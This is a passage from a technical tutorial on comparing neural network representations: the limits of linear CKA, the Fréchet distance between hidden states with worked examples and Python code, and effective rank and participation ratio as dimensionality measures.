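Large directions matter so much because the penalty is on the decoder's weights. Ordinary regression would use large weights to compensate for a direction with little variance. The penalty discourages this, so the prediction is strong along large directions and weak along small ones. Suppose the target is 1 for A and B and −1 for C and D. In the original toy cloud, $Kz$ is $18z$, and in the swapped cloud $Lz$ is $2z$. Both decoders recover the pattern perfectly, but the first prediction is nine times as strong as the second. In Harvey and colleagues' framework, penalising the size of the predictions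 instead of the weights turns the score into one based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which ignores invertible linear maps and would therefore give the swapped toy cloud a perfect score.

The random targets are the weaker part of the interpretation. Because their entries are uncorrelated, two nearly identical sentences receive unrelated target values, whereas most real tasks would give them similar ones. Two models can also agree closely on average and still disagree on a particular task. To check whether two models represent toxicity alike, for example, one can put the toxicity labels into $z$ and compare $Kz$ with $Lz$ directly. Harvey and colleagues suggest fixed targets of this kind for testing specific hypotheses. They also prove that if two clouds have a small Procrustes distance, after suitable scaling, their decoders must agree closely on average, but that close average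 agreement does not guarantee a small distance.

### The layer-matching test of 2019

Linear CKA became popular largely because of one test. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, starting each copy from different initial weights. For every layer of one network, they found the most similar layer in each of the others and counted the match as correct if both layers had the same position. They excluded the output layer, so guessing would be right about 11% of the time.

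The main alternatives were versions of CCA, which finds the pairs of directions in two representations that correlate best and summarises their correlations. SVCCA first discards the lowest-variance directions, and PWCCA weights the correlations by importance. Linear regression predicts one representation from the other and reports the share of variance explained. The researchers also tried CKA with an RBF kernel, which replaces the inner product with a similarity that decreases with distance. The kernel's bandwidth controls how quickly the similarity decreases, and here it was 0.4 times the median distance between inputs.

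They repeated the test on the encoders of ten transformers for English-to-German translation, using 75,804 tokens. The right-hand column is for hidden states recorded after each layer had added its output to the residual stream:

| Measure | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6% |
| CKA with RBF kernel | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 36.9% |
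| CCA (mean squared correlation) | 10.6% | 95.2% |
| SVCCA (mean squared correlation) | 15.1% | 84.7% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 87.0% |

In the best-known result, for convolutional networks, linear CKA matched far more layers than the alternatives did. Normalisation was essential, because the numerator of linear CKA alone matched only 22.2% of layers.

The transformer result is more relevant to language models, and linear CKA came second to last in it. It did better at other recording points, with 95.6% after the learned scaling step and 86.0% after the attention or feed-forward operation. So the 2019 test doesn't justify treating linear CKA as the best measure for a residual stream. The test also checks only whether the matching layer gets the highest score, so a measure could pass with scores of 0.3 for matching layers and 0.2 for all others.

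They also checked a CKA finding against independent evidence. In a network eight times as deep as the basic design, linear CKA showed that more than half of the layers closely resembled the last one. Consistent with this, the accuracy of classifiers fitted to each layer stopped improving less than halfway through the network. The deep network was also less accurate than the basic one, at 91.3% compared with 93.9%.

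### Moving points without changing function

The main objection to linear CKA is that it can change greatly while a network's behaviour hardly changes. Davari and colleagues explain this with a cloud of points in which all points except a group $S$ move a distance $c$ in one direction. The move doesn't affect the next layer's output if that layer's weights are perpendicular to the direction. But the variance along the direction grows with $c^2$, and linear CKA weights directions by their variance, so the new direction outweighs all the old ones when $c$ is large enough.

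At that point the second Gram matrix records little more than which points moved. Davari and colleagues prove that linear CKA between the original cloud and the altered one approaches

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert\bar{x}_S\rVert^2}{\overline{\lVert x\rVert^2}}\cdot\sqrt{\text{PR}}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of points that stayed, $\bar{x}_S$ is their average before the move, $\overline{\lVert x\rVert^2}$ is the average squared length of all points, and PR is the participation ratio of the original cloud.

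This limit does not depend on the direction of the move, but it depends strongly on which points move. In the toy cloud, moving B and D far away lowers linear CKA to 0.11. Moving C and D far away leaves it at 0.99, because C and D already lay opposite A and B along the main axis, so the move only widens an existing division.

Moving a single point far from the rest in one of the two representations can bring CKA close to zero. With 10,000 inputs, a participation ratio of 100 and a point that started at a typical distance from the centre, CKA approaches about 0.001 as the point moves farther away. This is similar to the problem with huge token vectors, except that only one of the two models has an outlier.

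Davari and colleagues first tested the theorem on 20,000 artificial points, split equally between two adjacent 1,000-dimensional cubes. Moving one cube away from the other preserved every distance within each cube and kept the cubes separate, but linear CKA fell below 0.2 after a fairly short move. The formula gives a limit of about 0.11 for this arrangement.

They then took a CIFAR-10 classifier's last-hidden-layer representations of 10,000 images. When they moved the representations of one class in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes, linear CKA between the original and modified sets fell to about 0. A single linear classifier still classified both sets with more than 90% accuracy. Moving the representation of just one image also lowered CKA, but it had to be moved much farther.

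In both tests the researchers moved the points by hand. In another experiment they let training find a way. They continued training a CIFAR-10 network with two goals, to keep its original outputs and to change the linear CKA between its own layers:

| Goal for linear CKA between layers | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9% | 66.0% |
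| First and last layer as similar as possible | 85.4% | 65.7% |
| All layers as similar as possible | 85.5% | 66.0% |
| All layers as different as possible | 85.4% | 65.5% |

The researchers could make the grid of CKA scores between layers look like a Christmas tree or a goblin while keeping accuracy at or above 85.3%. When they plotted the last hidden layer of a manipulated network, some images of a single class had moved far away from everything else, although the training objective did not specify this. Manipulation sometimes reduced accuracy more. In a vision transformer, making all the blocks as different as possible lowered accuracy from 88.7% to 85.2%.

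Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) had already found something similar in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*. They inserted a linear layer inside a trained image classifier, initially set to change nothing, and trained the layer to lower CKA while preserving accuracy. The CKA score between the hidden states before and after the layer fell below 0.7 with almost no loss of accuracy. When they used such a layer to connect two classifiers of the same type with different initial weights, the score averaged 0.92. A functionally harmless change within one network can thus look larger under CKA than the difference between two seeds.

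The problem also occurs in language models. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an attempt to make language models learn different features by training them to have low CKA with each other. CKA fell, but the models' outputs and gradients stayed very similar. The paper calls this a pathological solution because the models reached low CKA without learning to do anything differently.

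Noise can also lower the score. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives that adding strong random noise across many dimensions to one of two identical clouds lowers linear CKA to at most about $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $k$ is the number of dimensions in the original cloud and $n$ is the number of inputs. For 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, this limit is about 0.1.

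High linear CKA scores can also be misleading. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained on correct image labels with one trained on random labels and with an untrained one. In the early layers, linear CKA was fairly high for both comparisons, even though the filters looked completely different and were not equally useful for simple classifiers.

How damaging this is depends on what the score is used for. Moving a whole class of images far from the others changes the shape of the cloud, and it seems reasonable for a measure of shape to register that. A low score does not, however, show that the network works differently. The strongest manipulations came from deliberately optimising for CKA, which ordinary training runs don't do. Davari and colleagues say that some of these changes may not arise in many applications, and they urge most caution with models whose training history is unknown.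 But the dominant images in classifiers and the huge first tokens in language models arose without anyone optimising for CKA, so outliers need checking even in ordinary runs.

### Proposed replacements

One response is to make the measure more local by using an RBF kernel with a very short bandwidth. With a bandwidth of 0.2 times the median distance, CKA was unaffected when Davari and colleagues moved one of the two cubes. In the layer-matching test, however, this version identified only 80.6% of the layers in convolutional networks instead of 99.3%. The original problem returned at longer bandwidths, and as the bandwidth grows, CKA with an RBF kernel approaches linear CKA.

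*Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (Islam, Liu and Sarkar, 2025) introduces MKA, a measure that uses only the similarities between each input and its nearest neighbours. These similarities add up to the same total for every input, so a distant outlier can't dominate. In a version of the two-cube test, MKA settled at a fairly high value as the clouds moved apart, while ordinary CKA kept falling.

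Islam and colleagues also ran MKA on ReSi, a benchmark whose tests include whether a measure tracks differences in accuracy and whether it can identify models trained on partly random labels. MKA ranked best on images, but despite its robustness, ordinary CKA clearly ranked best on the language models BERT and ALBERT. This version of CKA used an RBF kernel at the median bandwidth, which they treat as a stand-in for linear CKA.

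*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) proposes a similarity score based on latent functional maps, which relate functions on one point cloud to functions on the other. The score stayed stable under shifts that kept the classes linearly separable, while CKA declined. In a layer comparison across ten CIFAR-10 networks, it behaved much like CKA.

The benchmark result supports keeping linear CKA for comparing two language-model runs and adding a nearest-neighbour measure. If linear CKA is low but the neighbours still match, the likely cause is a few outliers or a group of inputs that moved together. Plotting each run's representations along their top two principal directions will usually show which.

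## Computing the Fréchet distance between hidden states

Linear CKA discards the position and size of each cloud. The Fréchet distance keeps both, along with the directions in which each cloud varies. Computing it requires only the average hidden state of each model, $m_1$ and $m_2$, and the two covariance matrices, $S_1$ and $S_2$:

$$\text{FD}=\lVert m_1-m_2\rVert^2+\text{Tr}\left(S_1+S_2-2\left(S_1^{1/2}S_2S_1^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\right)$$

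Dowson and Landau derived this formula for Gaussians in *The Fréchet distance between multivariate normal distributions* (1982). *Relative Translation Invariant Wasserstein Distance* (2024) credits three other papers from 1982 to 1984 with the same result.

### The mean term and the covariance term

The points of the first Gaussian can be moved in many ways to form the second, and the Fréchet distance is the lowest possible average of the squared distances they move. The mean term, $\lVert m_1-m_2\rVert^2$, is the part of that average that comes from moving the centre. If fine-tuning adds the same vector to every hidden state, only this term changes.

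The covariance term measures how much one cloud must be reshaped to match the other once their centres coincide. $\text{Tr}\,S_1$ and $\text{Tr}\,S_2$ are the total variances of the two clouds. The matrix $S_1^{1/2}$ has the same principal directions as $S_1$, but its eigenvalues are standard deviations instead of variances. The trace of the final square root is large when both clouds spread along the same directions. If the covariances are identical, this trace equals $\text{Tr}\,S_1$ and the whole covariance term is zero. Dowson and Landau also showed that the square root of the covariance term is a metric, so it satisfies the triangle inequality.

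The formula becomes much simpler when the two clouds share their principal directions. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be their standard deviations along direction $i$. Then $S_1^{1/2}S_2S_1^{1/2}$ has eigenvalues $a_i^2b_i^2$, its square root has eigenvalues $a_ib_i$, and the covariance term is

$$\sum_i\left(a_i^2+b_i^2-2a_ib_i\right)=\sum_i(a_i-b_i)^2$$

*Theoretical guidelines for annealed Langevin dynamics in compositional simulation-based inference* (2026) uses the same simplification, written as the squared Frobenius norm of $S_1^{1/2}-S_2^{1/2}$.

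Let the toy cloud represent the base model's hidden states. Its centre is (3, 2), and its standard deviations are 2.45 along $(1,1)$ and 0.82 along $(1,-1)$. Suppose fine-tuning moves the centre to (4, 3) and makes the cloud round, with a standard deviation of 2.45 in every direction. The mean term is $1^2+1^2=2$. The long axis adds nothing to the covariance term because its standard deviation is unchanged, and the short axis adds $(2.45-0.82)^2=2.67$, so the Fréchet distance is 4.67.

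The full formula gives the same covariance term. The total variances are 6.67 and 12, and $S_1^{1/2}S_2S_1^{1/2}$ has eigenvalues 36 and 4, so its square root has trace $6+2=8$. The term is therefore $6.67+12-2\cdot 8=2.67$.

Rotating the toy cloud by 90 degrees about its centre exchanges the two standard deviations. Each axis then adds 2.67, for the total distance of 5.33 given earlier. A rotation of 45 degrees gives a distance of 2.34, which must be computed with the full formula because the principal directions no longer coincide.

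### The Gaussian assumption

Hidden states are rarely normally distributed. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, note that even the image features the distance is most often used to compare fail tests of normality. Hidden states that fall into separate clusters would also fail.

The Fréchet distance formula is still meaningful when hidden states aren't Gaussian, because it uses only means and covariances. According to *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025), the covariance term is the lowest possible transport cost between two centred distributions with the given covariances, Gaussian or not. The Fréchet distance is therefore a lower bound on the true transport cost, and a value of zero doesn't prove that two sets of hidden states have the same distribution. One model may put its inputs into two tight groups while the other spreads them evenly, and the distance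 will still be zero if the means and covariances agree.

### Numerical computation

Lee and Kim warn that many programs apply a general matrix square root to the product $S_1S_2$, which can return spurious imaginary numbers when a covariance matrix lacks full rank. The reference code for a protein version of the measure, which works in 32 dimensions, failed on a set of 32 structures for this reason but ran on 40. Lee and Kim use 64-bit numbers and take every square root from an eigendecomposition. The version below needs no matrix square root:

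```python
def frechet(X, Y):
    shift = ((X.mean(axis=0) - Y.mean(axis=0)) ** 2).sum()
    X = (X - X.mean(axis=0)) / np.sqrt(len(X) - 1)
    Y = (Y - Y.mean(axis=0)) / np.sqrt(len(Y) - 1)
    A = np.linalg.qr(X, mode="r")
    B = np.linalg.qr(Y, mode="r")
    root = np.linalg.svd(A @ B.T, compute_uv=False).sum()
    return shift + (A ** 2).sum() + (B ** 2).sum() - 2 * root
```

Here `A.T @ A` equals $S_1$, `B.T @ B` equals $S_2$, and the singular values of `A @ B.T` sum to the trace of the matrix square root in the formula. If the means and covariances are already saved, PyTorch's `torchaudio.functional.frechet_distance` can compute the distance from them directly. It is best to report the mean and covariance terms separately, because the first measures a shift of the whole cloud and the second measures a change in its shape. Using too few inputs biases the estimate.

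### From scoring images to comparing models

The Fréchet distance became popular in machine learning through image generation. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel et al., 2017) introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) to score generative adversarial networks. FID passes real and generated images through Inception, an image classifier, and computes the Fréchet distance between the two sets of features. Researchers later used other networks to score video, audio and protein structures in the same way. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) applied the idea to text with a sentence encoder and found that the score could be sensitive to sentence length.

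These uses all pass two sets of inputs through one fixed network, whereas a comparison of training runs passes one set of inputs through two networks. The same formula applies, and it still doesn't require paired inputs. But FID's two sets of features share a coordinate system because the same network produces both, and the hidden states of two runs need not share one. FID scores computed with the same encoder also share a scale, while every language model has its own. Finally, a low FID is treated as a good result, but a low distance between two runs shows only that the means and covariances of their hidden states are close.

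*Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) uses the older design to measure how fine-tuning changes an image generator, comparing images from the fine-tuned and pretrained generators through separate, fixed encoders. This measures a change in outputs, not in the generator's hidden states. Even with this design, computing the distance for each prompt gives values far larger than ordinary FID scores, and the paper treats them as meaningful only relative to one another.

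### Units, size and width

The Fréchet distance is in units of squared activation, so doubling every activation in both models multiplies it by four. It is also a sum over dimensions, so it tends to grow with a layer's width.

A few large activations can therefore dominate the distance. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, where single activations reach about 8,000, shifting the mean of one such dimension by 1% of that value would add 6,400 to the distance. Shifting the means of a thousand other dimensions by 1 each would add only 1,000. *Domain Adaptation via Feature Refinement* (2025) reports distances from 4.77 to 13,664 for a classifier's features in one table. The table's caption and the paper's text give different accounts of what is being compared, so the table only illustrates how widely the values can range. No fixed threshold could separate small from large distances across models.

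One remedy is to rescale both clouds by the covariance of a reference cloud. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) does this because layers with large activations would otherwise dominate the sum over layers. In one dimension, the rescaling divides the distance by the reference variance. In many dimensions, it gives the directions with the least variance as much weight as those with the most, so noise in the spectral tail may dominate the distance. A milder option is to divide the Fréchet distance by the base model's total variance. In the worked example, this gives $4.67/6.67=0.70$, which has no units but still reflects changes in the size of the cloud.

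### Runs without a common coordinate system

The formula subtracts one mean from the other and multiplies the two covariance matrices. Both operations require the hidden states to have equal width, and they make sense only if each column has the same meaning in both models. A base model and its fine-tuned descendant usually meet these conditions, but models trained from different seeds do not, even when their widths match.

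*Measured or Real?* (2026) compares image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with three seeds, using 512 features per test image. The correlation between the same column in two seeds averaged 0.005 before alignment and 0.902 after.

The usual alignment is a Procrustes rotation, the orthogonal matrix $Q$ that brings the rows of $X_cQ$ as close as possible to the matching rows of $Y_c$. If the singular value decomposition of $X_c^\top Y_c$ is $U\Sigma V^\top$, then $Q=UV^\top$. Multiplying the first model's hidden states by $Q$ also rotates their mean. The alignment removes any real difference between the models that amounts to a rotation or reflection.

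This alignment needs paired inputs, although the Fréchet distance itself does not. A rotation in 4,096 dimensions also has about 8.4 million free parameters, so it can fit noise. *Measured or Real?* fitted its alignment on one half of the test images and evaluated it on the other half, which is a sensible precaution here too. For networks whose responses vary randomly, *Representational dissimilarity metric spaces for stochastic neural networks* (2022) fits a separate Gaussian to the responses to each input and alternates between improving the rotation and recomputing the distance.

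A Procrustes rotation minimises the distance between paired rows, but it can increase the Fréchet distance. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) shows that replacing the covariance matrices in the covariance term of the Fréchet distance with the two Gram matrices gives the Procrustes distance.

Comparing only the spectra requires no alignment. Each model's standard deviations are sorted from largest to smallest, and the squared differences between the two lists are summed. This sum is the smallest covariance term that any rotation could produce. It does not depend on each model's mean, which directions carry the variance, or which inputs lie where.

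Dandapanthula, Podkopaev and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transportation and Alignment Between Gaussian Measures*, develop a related distance that ignores rotation and allows unequal widths. For centred clouds, it compares the sorted variances instead of the standard deviations, counting missing dimensions as zeros. They took 1,000 texts from each of two datasets and compared the language model BERT with 23 models distilled from it, using a version of the distance that also includes the means. Some of the smaller models preserved BERT's distribution almost as well as the larger ones.

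Dividing each covariance matrix by its total variance removes differences in overall size, but the result still depends on the axes. Krishnagopal (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation*, uses this version to follow small networks through training, where all checkpoints share coordinates. The covariance term then ranges from 0 to 2, and the mean is not used. Krishnagopal found that the distance between the first and last checkpoints did not predict how much a network's representation would drift in further training, but the length of the path between them divided by that distance did, even after accounting for task complexity.

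The table applies each option to the centered toy cloud and an altered copy:

| Change to the copy | Fréchet distance | After Procrustes rotation | Sorted standard deviations | Covariances divided by total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated by 90 degrees | 5.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Doubled in size | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 0 |
| Shifted by (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Inputs B and C swapped | 0 | 5.33 | 0 | 0 |

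In the last row, the best match between paired rows is a reflection that flips one column. It brings the inputs closer together on average but leaves the two ellipses pointing in different directions.

### Studies of two models' hidden states

Few studies have applied the full Fréchet distance to the hidden states of two models. *AEGIS* (Singh, 2026) comes close. Singh fine-tuned PaliGemma2-3B, a model that takes images and text, on robotic manipulation tasks while trying to preserve its ability to answer questions about images. Before fine-tuning, Singh recorded the mean and variance of every hidden dimension at each of 26 layers, using 3,000 question-answering examples. During fine-tuning, the method computed a Fréchet distance at each layer between these values and those of the current batch. Whenever a weight update would have increased the distance, the method removed the part of the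 update that caused the increase. Accuracy on a question-answering benchmark was 60.15% before fine-tuning and 60.23% after.

The method worked as a training aid, but its distances are hard to interpret as drift. The recorded values came from question-answering data and the later ones from robot data, so the distance reflects both changes in the model and differences between the inputs. Singh also used only the variance of each dimension, not the covariances. This saves a lot of computation, but it would give a distance of zero between the toy cloud and its 90-degree rotation, because both columns keep their variance of 10/3.

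Other studies use only part of the Fréchet distance, or a related measure. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures how far fine-tuning moves the average hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. This distance is the square root of the mean term. On the Qwen model, the paper's fine-tuning method moved the average less than standard fine-tuning did on most benchmarks. A change in the spread of the hidden states would not affect this distance.

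*Multi-Task Fine-Tuning Enables Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Atomistic Models* (2026) uses the 1-Wasserstein distance, which averages distances rather than squared distances, to measure how far fine-tuning moves the hidden states of models of atoms and molecules. On inputs unlike the training data, ordinary fine-tuning moved them by 6.54 and a multi-task method by 1.97. Zero is not a good target, according to the paper, because a model with completely frozen hidden states performed poorly on the new task.

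### Which directions carry the distance

A single number doesn't show where two clouds differ. Lee and Kim solve this by splitting the Fréchet distance into contributions from individual directions. They start from the cheapest way to turn the first Gaussian into the second, which sends each point $x$ to

$$T(x)=m_2+A(x-m_1),\qquad A=S_1^{-1/2}\left(S_1^{1/2}S_2S_1^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}S_1^{-1/2}$$

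The contribution of a direction $w$ of length 1, which they call the directional Fréchet distance, is the average squared movement along it:

$$\text{FD}(w)=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(w^\top(x-T(x))\right)^2\right]=w^\top Mw$$

The matrix $M$ is the average of $(x-T(x))(x-T(x))^\top$. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of a movement is the sum of its squared components along any $d$ perpendicular directions (an orthonormal basis), so the contributions of these directions add up to the whole Fréchet distance. In the worked example, $(1,1)$ contributes 2 and $(1,-1)$ contributes 2.67, while the two original columns contribute 2.33 each. Both pairs add up to 4.67.

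The eigenvectors of $M$ are the most informative basis, because the top one accounts for the largest share of the distance that any single direction can. Lee and Kim computed them for images from the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 30,000 photographs from the COCO dataset. The FID was 14.6, and one direction out of 2,048 accounted for 24.0% of it. The next two accounted for 3.8% and 2.5%. The top direction mostly separated cluttered scenes from simple pictures of a single subject. It was nearly parallel to the difference between the two means (cosine 0.99), and the mean term made up 85% of its contribution.

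Lee and Kim then varied the number of sampling steps, the rounds of refinement that turn noise into an image, from 15 to 50. More steps improved the images according to ImageReward, a learned quality score, but also raised the FID. The top direction accounted for about two thirds of the net rise, because the average generated image moved further towards simple compositions. The combined contribution of the top 440 or so directions grew by 1.62 times the net rise, while the contribution of the remaining directions fell, offsetting the excess.

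Lee and Kim studied images, videos and proteins, but the same decomposition works for a base model and its fine-tuned version:

1. Record both models' hidden states at one layer on the same probe set, with more inputs than hidden dimensions.
2. Compute $M$ and its eigenvectors, and divide each eigenvalue by the Fréchet distance to get that direction's share.
3. Split each contribution into the mean part, $(w^\top(m_1-m_2))^2$, and the covariance part, which is the rest.
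4. Sort the probe texts by their position along each top direction and read the texts at both ends.
5. To follow fine-tuning over time, keep the directions from the last checkpoint fixed and compute their contributions at every earlier one.

If narrow fine-tuning adds nearly the same vector to every hidden state, the top direction should be nearly parallel to the mean difference, and the covariance part along it should be small. A large covariance part would indicate that fine-tuning changed how the hidden states spread along that direction. One can also test a specific hypothesis by choosing $w$ in advance, for example as the difference between the average hidden states of toxic and harmless texts.

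A direction's contribution can be larger than the Fréchet distance between the two clouds' projections onto it. When the toy cloud rotates by 90 degrees, the variance of each column stays the same, so the distance between the projections onto each column is zero. But each column contributes 2.67, because the points must move along both columns to reverse the correlation between them.

Each token's hidden state in a base model can be paired with the same token's hidden state in the fine-tuned version, and *Less is More* (2025) uses this pairing to compare the two models point by point. The pairing also provides a check on the Fréchet distance, because it lets us measure how far each hidden state moved. The average squared movement is at least as large as the Fréchet distance, provided the covariances are computed by dividing by $n$. Swapping inputs B and C in the toy cloud, for example, gives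 an average squared movement of 10 but a Fréchet distance of 0. In a real model, a gap like this means that inputs have moved relative to one another in ways that the means and covariances don't capture.

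## Measuring dimensionality with effective rank and participation ratio

Effective rank and the participation ratio each measure how many directions a single cloud of activations uses, so they can be compared across runs without paired inputs, alignment or representations of equal width.

The ordinary rank counts the nonzero eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. It is of little use here because noise gives almost every direction some variance, so a layer with 4,096 dimensions will usually have a rank close to 4,096 if there are enough inputs. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar et al., 2025) describes the participation ratio as a softer count. Adding one tiny eigenvalue raises the rank by 1 but barely changes the participation ratio.

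### Two counts from one spectrum

Both measures start by dividing each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ by the sum of all eigenvalues. The result, $p_i$, is direction $i$'s share of the total variance. The shares add up to 1, so we can treat them like probabilities:

$$\text{ER}=\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\right),\qquad \text{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}=\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

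If $K$ directions share the variance equally and the others have none, both measures equal $K$. The toy cloud has variance shares of 0.9 and 0.1, so its effective rank is 1.38 and its participation ratio is 1.22.

A more realistic spectrum has one eigenvalue of 50 and 100 eigenvalues of 0.5. The large eigenvalue accounts for half of the total variance of 100, and the small ones together account for the other half. The participation ratio is $100^2/(50^2+100\times0.5^2)=10{,}000/2{,}525$, or about 4.0. The entropy is $0.5\ln 2+0.5\ln 200=\ln 20$, so the effective rank is 20.

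The two formulas belong to one family. Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, derives both from the Rényi entropy, which has an adjustable order $q$:

$$H_q=\frac{1}{1-q}\ln\sum_i p_i^q$$

As $q$ approaches 1, the Rényi entropy becomes the Shannon entropy, whose exponential is the effective rank. At $q=2$, the exponential of the Rényi entropy is the participation ratio. Higher orders give more weight to large eigenvalues. For the example spectrum, order 0 gives 101 (the ordinary rank), order 1 gives 20, order 2 gives 4.0 and infinite order gives 2, which is 1 divided by the largest share.

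The participation ratio cannot exceed the effective rank computed from the same shares $p_i$. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) derives this from Jensen's inequality. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so $\ln\sum_i p_i\,p_i\ge\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$. Negating both sides and exponentiating gives $\text{PR}\le\text{ER}$.

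Del Giudice notes that ecologists use the same formulas to compute an effective number of species, and the analogy helps explain the participation ratio. Suppose we pick two directions at random, each with probability equal to its share of the variance. The chance of picking the same direction twice is $\sum_i p_i^2$, and the participation ratio is 1 divided by that chance. In the example, the chance is 0.2525, of which 0.25 comes from the long direction.

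Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank* (2007), interpret effective rank using a 1960 result by Campbell. For $R$ vectors drawn independently from a cloud with 101 principal directions, there are $101^R$ ways to choose one direction for each vector. If the cloud has the example spectrum and $R$ is large, about $20^R$ of these combinations account for almost all the variance, which corresponds to an average of about 20 directions per vector.

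### What each count detects

Deleting half of the tail leaves 50 and fifty eigenvalues of 0.5. The participation ratio falls from 4.0 to 2.2 and the effective rank from 20 to 7.0. Other changes to the spectrum show why the two react differently:

| Spectrum | Participation ratio | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| One eigenvalue of 50, one hundred of 0.5 | 4.0 | 20 |
| Half of the tail deleted | 2.2 | 7.0 |
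| Long direction doubled to 100 | 2.2 | 8.8 |
| Long direction split into two of 25 | 7.8 | 28 |
| Tail gathered into ten eigenvalues of 5 | 3.6 | 6.3 |
| Tail spread over 1,000 eigenvalues of 0.05 | 4.0 | 63 |

In the last two rows, the tail holds half of the variance, spread over ten directions in one row and a thousand in the other. Effective rank differs tenfold between these rows, while the participation ratio hardly changes, so the participation ratio depends very little on how many directions the tail contains. It fell when half of the tail was removed because the long direction's share of the variance rose from 50% to 67%. Splitting the long direction nearly doubles the participation ratio but raises effective rank by only 41%.

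*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) likewise predicts that the two measures will usually agree but will differ when the spectrum has a heavy tail. If effective rank falls while the participation ratio stays steady, the change is probably in the tail. A large change in the participation ratio suggests a change in the dominant directions or in their weight relative to the rest.

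In the second and third rows of the table, deleting half of the tail and doubling the long direction give almost the same pair of numbers, because both measures depend only on each direction's share of the total variance. A reported "collapse" may therefore mean that small directions disappeared, or that one direction grew while the others stayed the same. The total variance is 75 after the deletion and 150 after the doubling, so it is worth reporting together with the few largest eigenvalues to distinguish the two cases.

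Centering affects both measures. If the mean of the example cloud lies 30 units from the origin along the long direction, skipping centering adds 900 to the largest eigenvalue. The participation ratio then drops to 1.1 and the effective rank to 1.5. Centering does not remove the effect of a huge first-token vector, so that row still has to be removed.

Neither count can exceed the number of rows or the number of columns in the table, whichever is smaller, as *BenchScope* (2026) points out for the participation ratio. Even well below that limit, using too few inputs biases the participation ratio, usually downwards, so a fair comparison between two models requires the same number of inputs for each.

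### Eigenvalues or singular values

Papers use the name "effective rank" for two different quantities. Roy and Vetterli defined it for any matrix, using the matrix's singular values in place of $\lambda_i$. For a covariance matrix, the singular values are the eigenvalues, which are variances. For a centered table of hidden states, they are proportional to the corresponding standard deviations. The effective rank therefore depends on which matrix is used.

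Effective rank is always at least as high when computed from the table's singular values as from the eigenvalues, because taking square roots flattens the spectrum. A cloud with eigenvalues 8, 1 and 1 has an effective rank of 2.6 by singular values and 1.9 by eigenvalues, while its participation ratio is 1.5. The gap widens when the tail is long. For the spectrum with one eigenvalue of 50 and one hundred of 0.5, the effective rank is 89 by singular values and 20 by eigenvalues. Removing half of the tail lowers these to 41 and 7.0.

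Both versions are in current use, and papers cite the 2007 paper for both. Haggi-Mani and Rish use the singular values of the table in their work on small networks. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* uses eigenvalues and attributes that version to Roy and Vetterli. The attribution is partly justified, because Roy and Vetterli illustrate the idea with the covariance matrix of two strongly correlated variables. But effective ranks from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same formula.

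Eigenvalues are the better choice for hidden states. They put effective rank in the same family as the participation ratio, and the interpretation in terms of repeated draws then applies to the cloud itself. The singular values of the table would describe a different cloud, whose variances equal the original's standard deviations. This function returns both measures:

```python
def dimensionality(X):
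    X = X - X.mean(axis=0)
    lam = np.linalg.svd(X, compute_uv=False) ** 2
    p = lam / lam.sum()
    p = p[p > 0]
    return np.exp(-(p * np.log(p)).sum()), 1 / (p ** 2).sum()
```

The squaring in the third line turns singular values into eigenvalues. Without it, the first output would be the singular-value version of effective rank, and the second would no longer be the participation ratio.

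### Equal counts, unrelated directions

Two models can have the same effective rank and participation ratio even if their representations are unrelated. Suppose the probe set has 1,000 texts, half in English and half in French, with each language split evenly between medicine and law. The highest-variance direction separates the languages in one model and the topics in the other, and the remaining directions are also uncorrelated between the models. Both clouds can have the example spectrum, with an effective rank of 20 and a participation ratio of 4.0, while linear CKA between them is 0. If the models share a coordinate system and their clouds vary along perpendicular directions, the covariance term of the Fréchet distance is 200, the largest value possible for two clouds with a total variance of 100 each.

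Linear CKA can also stay high when dimensionality falls sharply. It is 0.998 between the example cloud and a copy without half of its tail, although the copy's effective rank is almost two thirds lower. A dimensionality measure can therefore reveal a change that linear CKA nearly misses, but equal dimensionality is not evidence that two models represent the inputs alike.

The count also doesn't describe a cloud's shape. Del Giudice describes a long ellipsoid that has an effective rank of exactly 2 but looks nothing like a flat disc. The example cloud has a participation ratio of 4.0 but no group of four main directions. Its top four directions explain only 51.5% of the variance, whereas Chun and colleagues cite a finding that the top directions typically explain 70 to 80% when their number matches the participation ratio.

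The count also differs from the number of coordinates needed to locate a point, which Del Giudice calls intrinsic dimensionality. Points spread evenly around a circle need only one coordinate, the angle, but both measures give 2 because the circle extends equally in two directions.

### Three phases of pretraining

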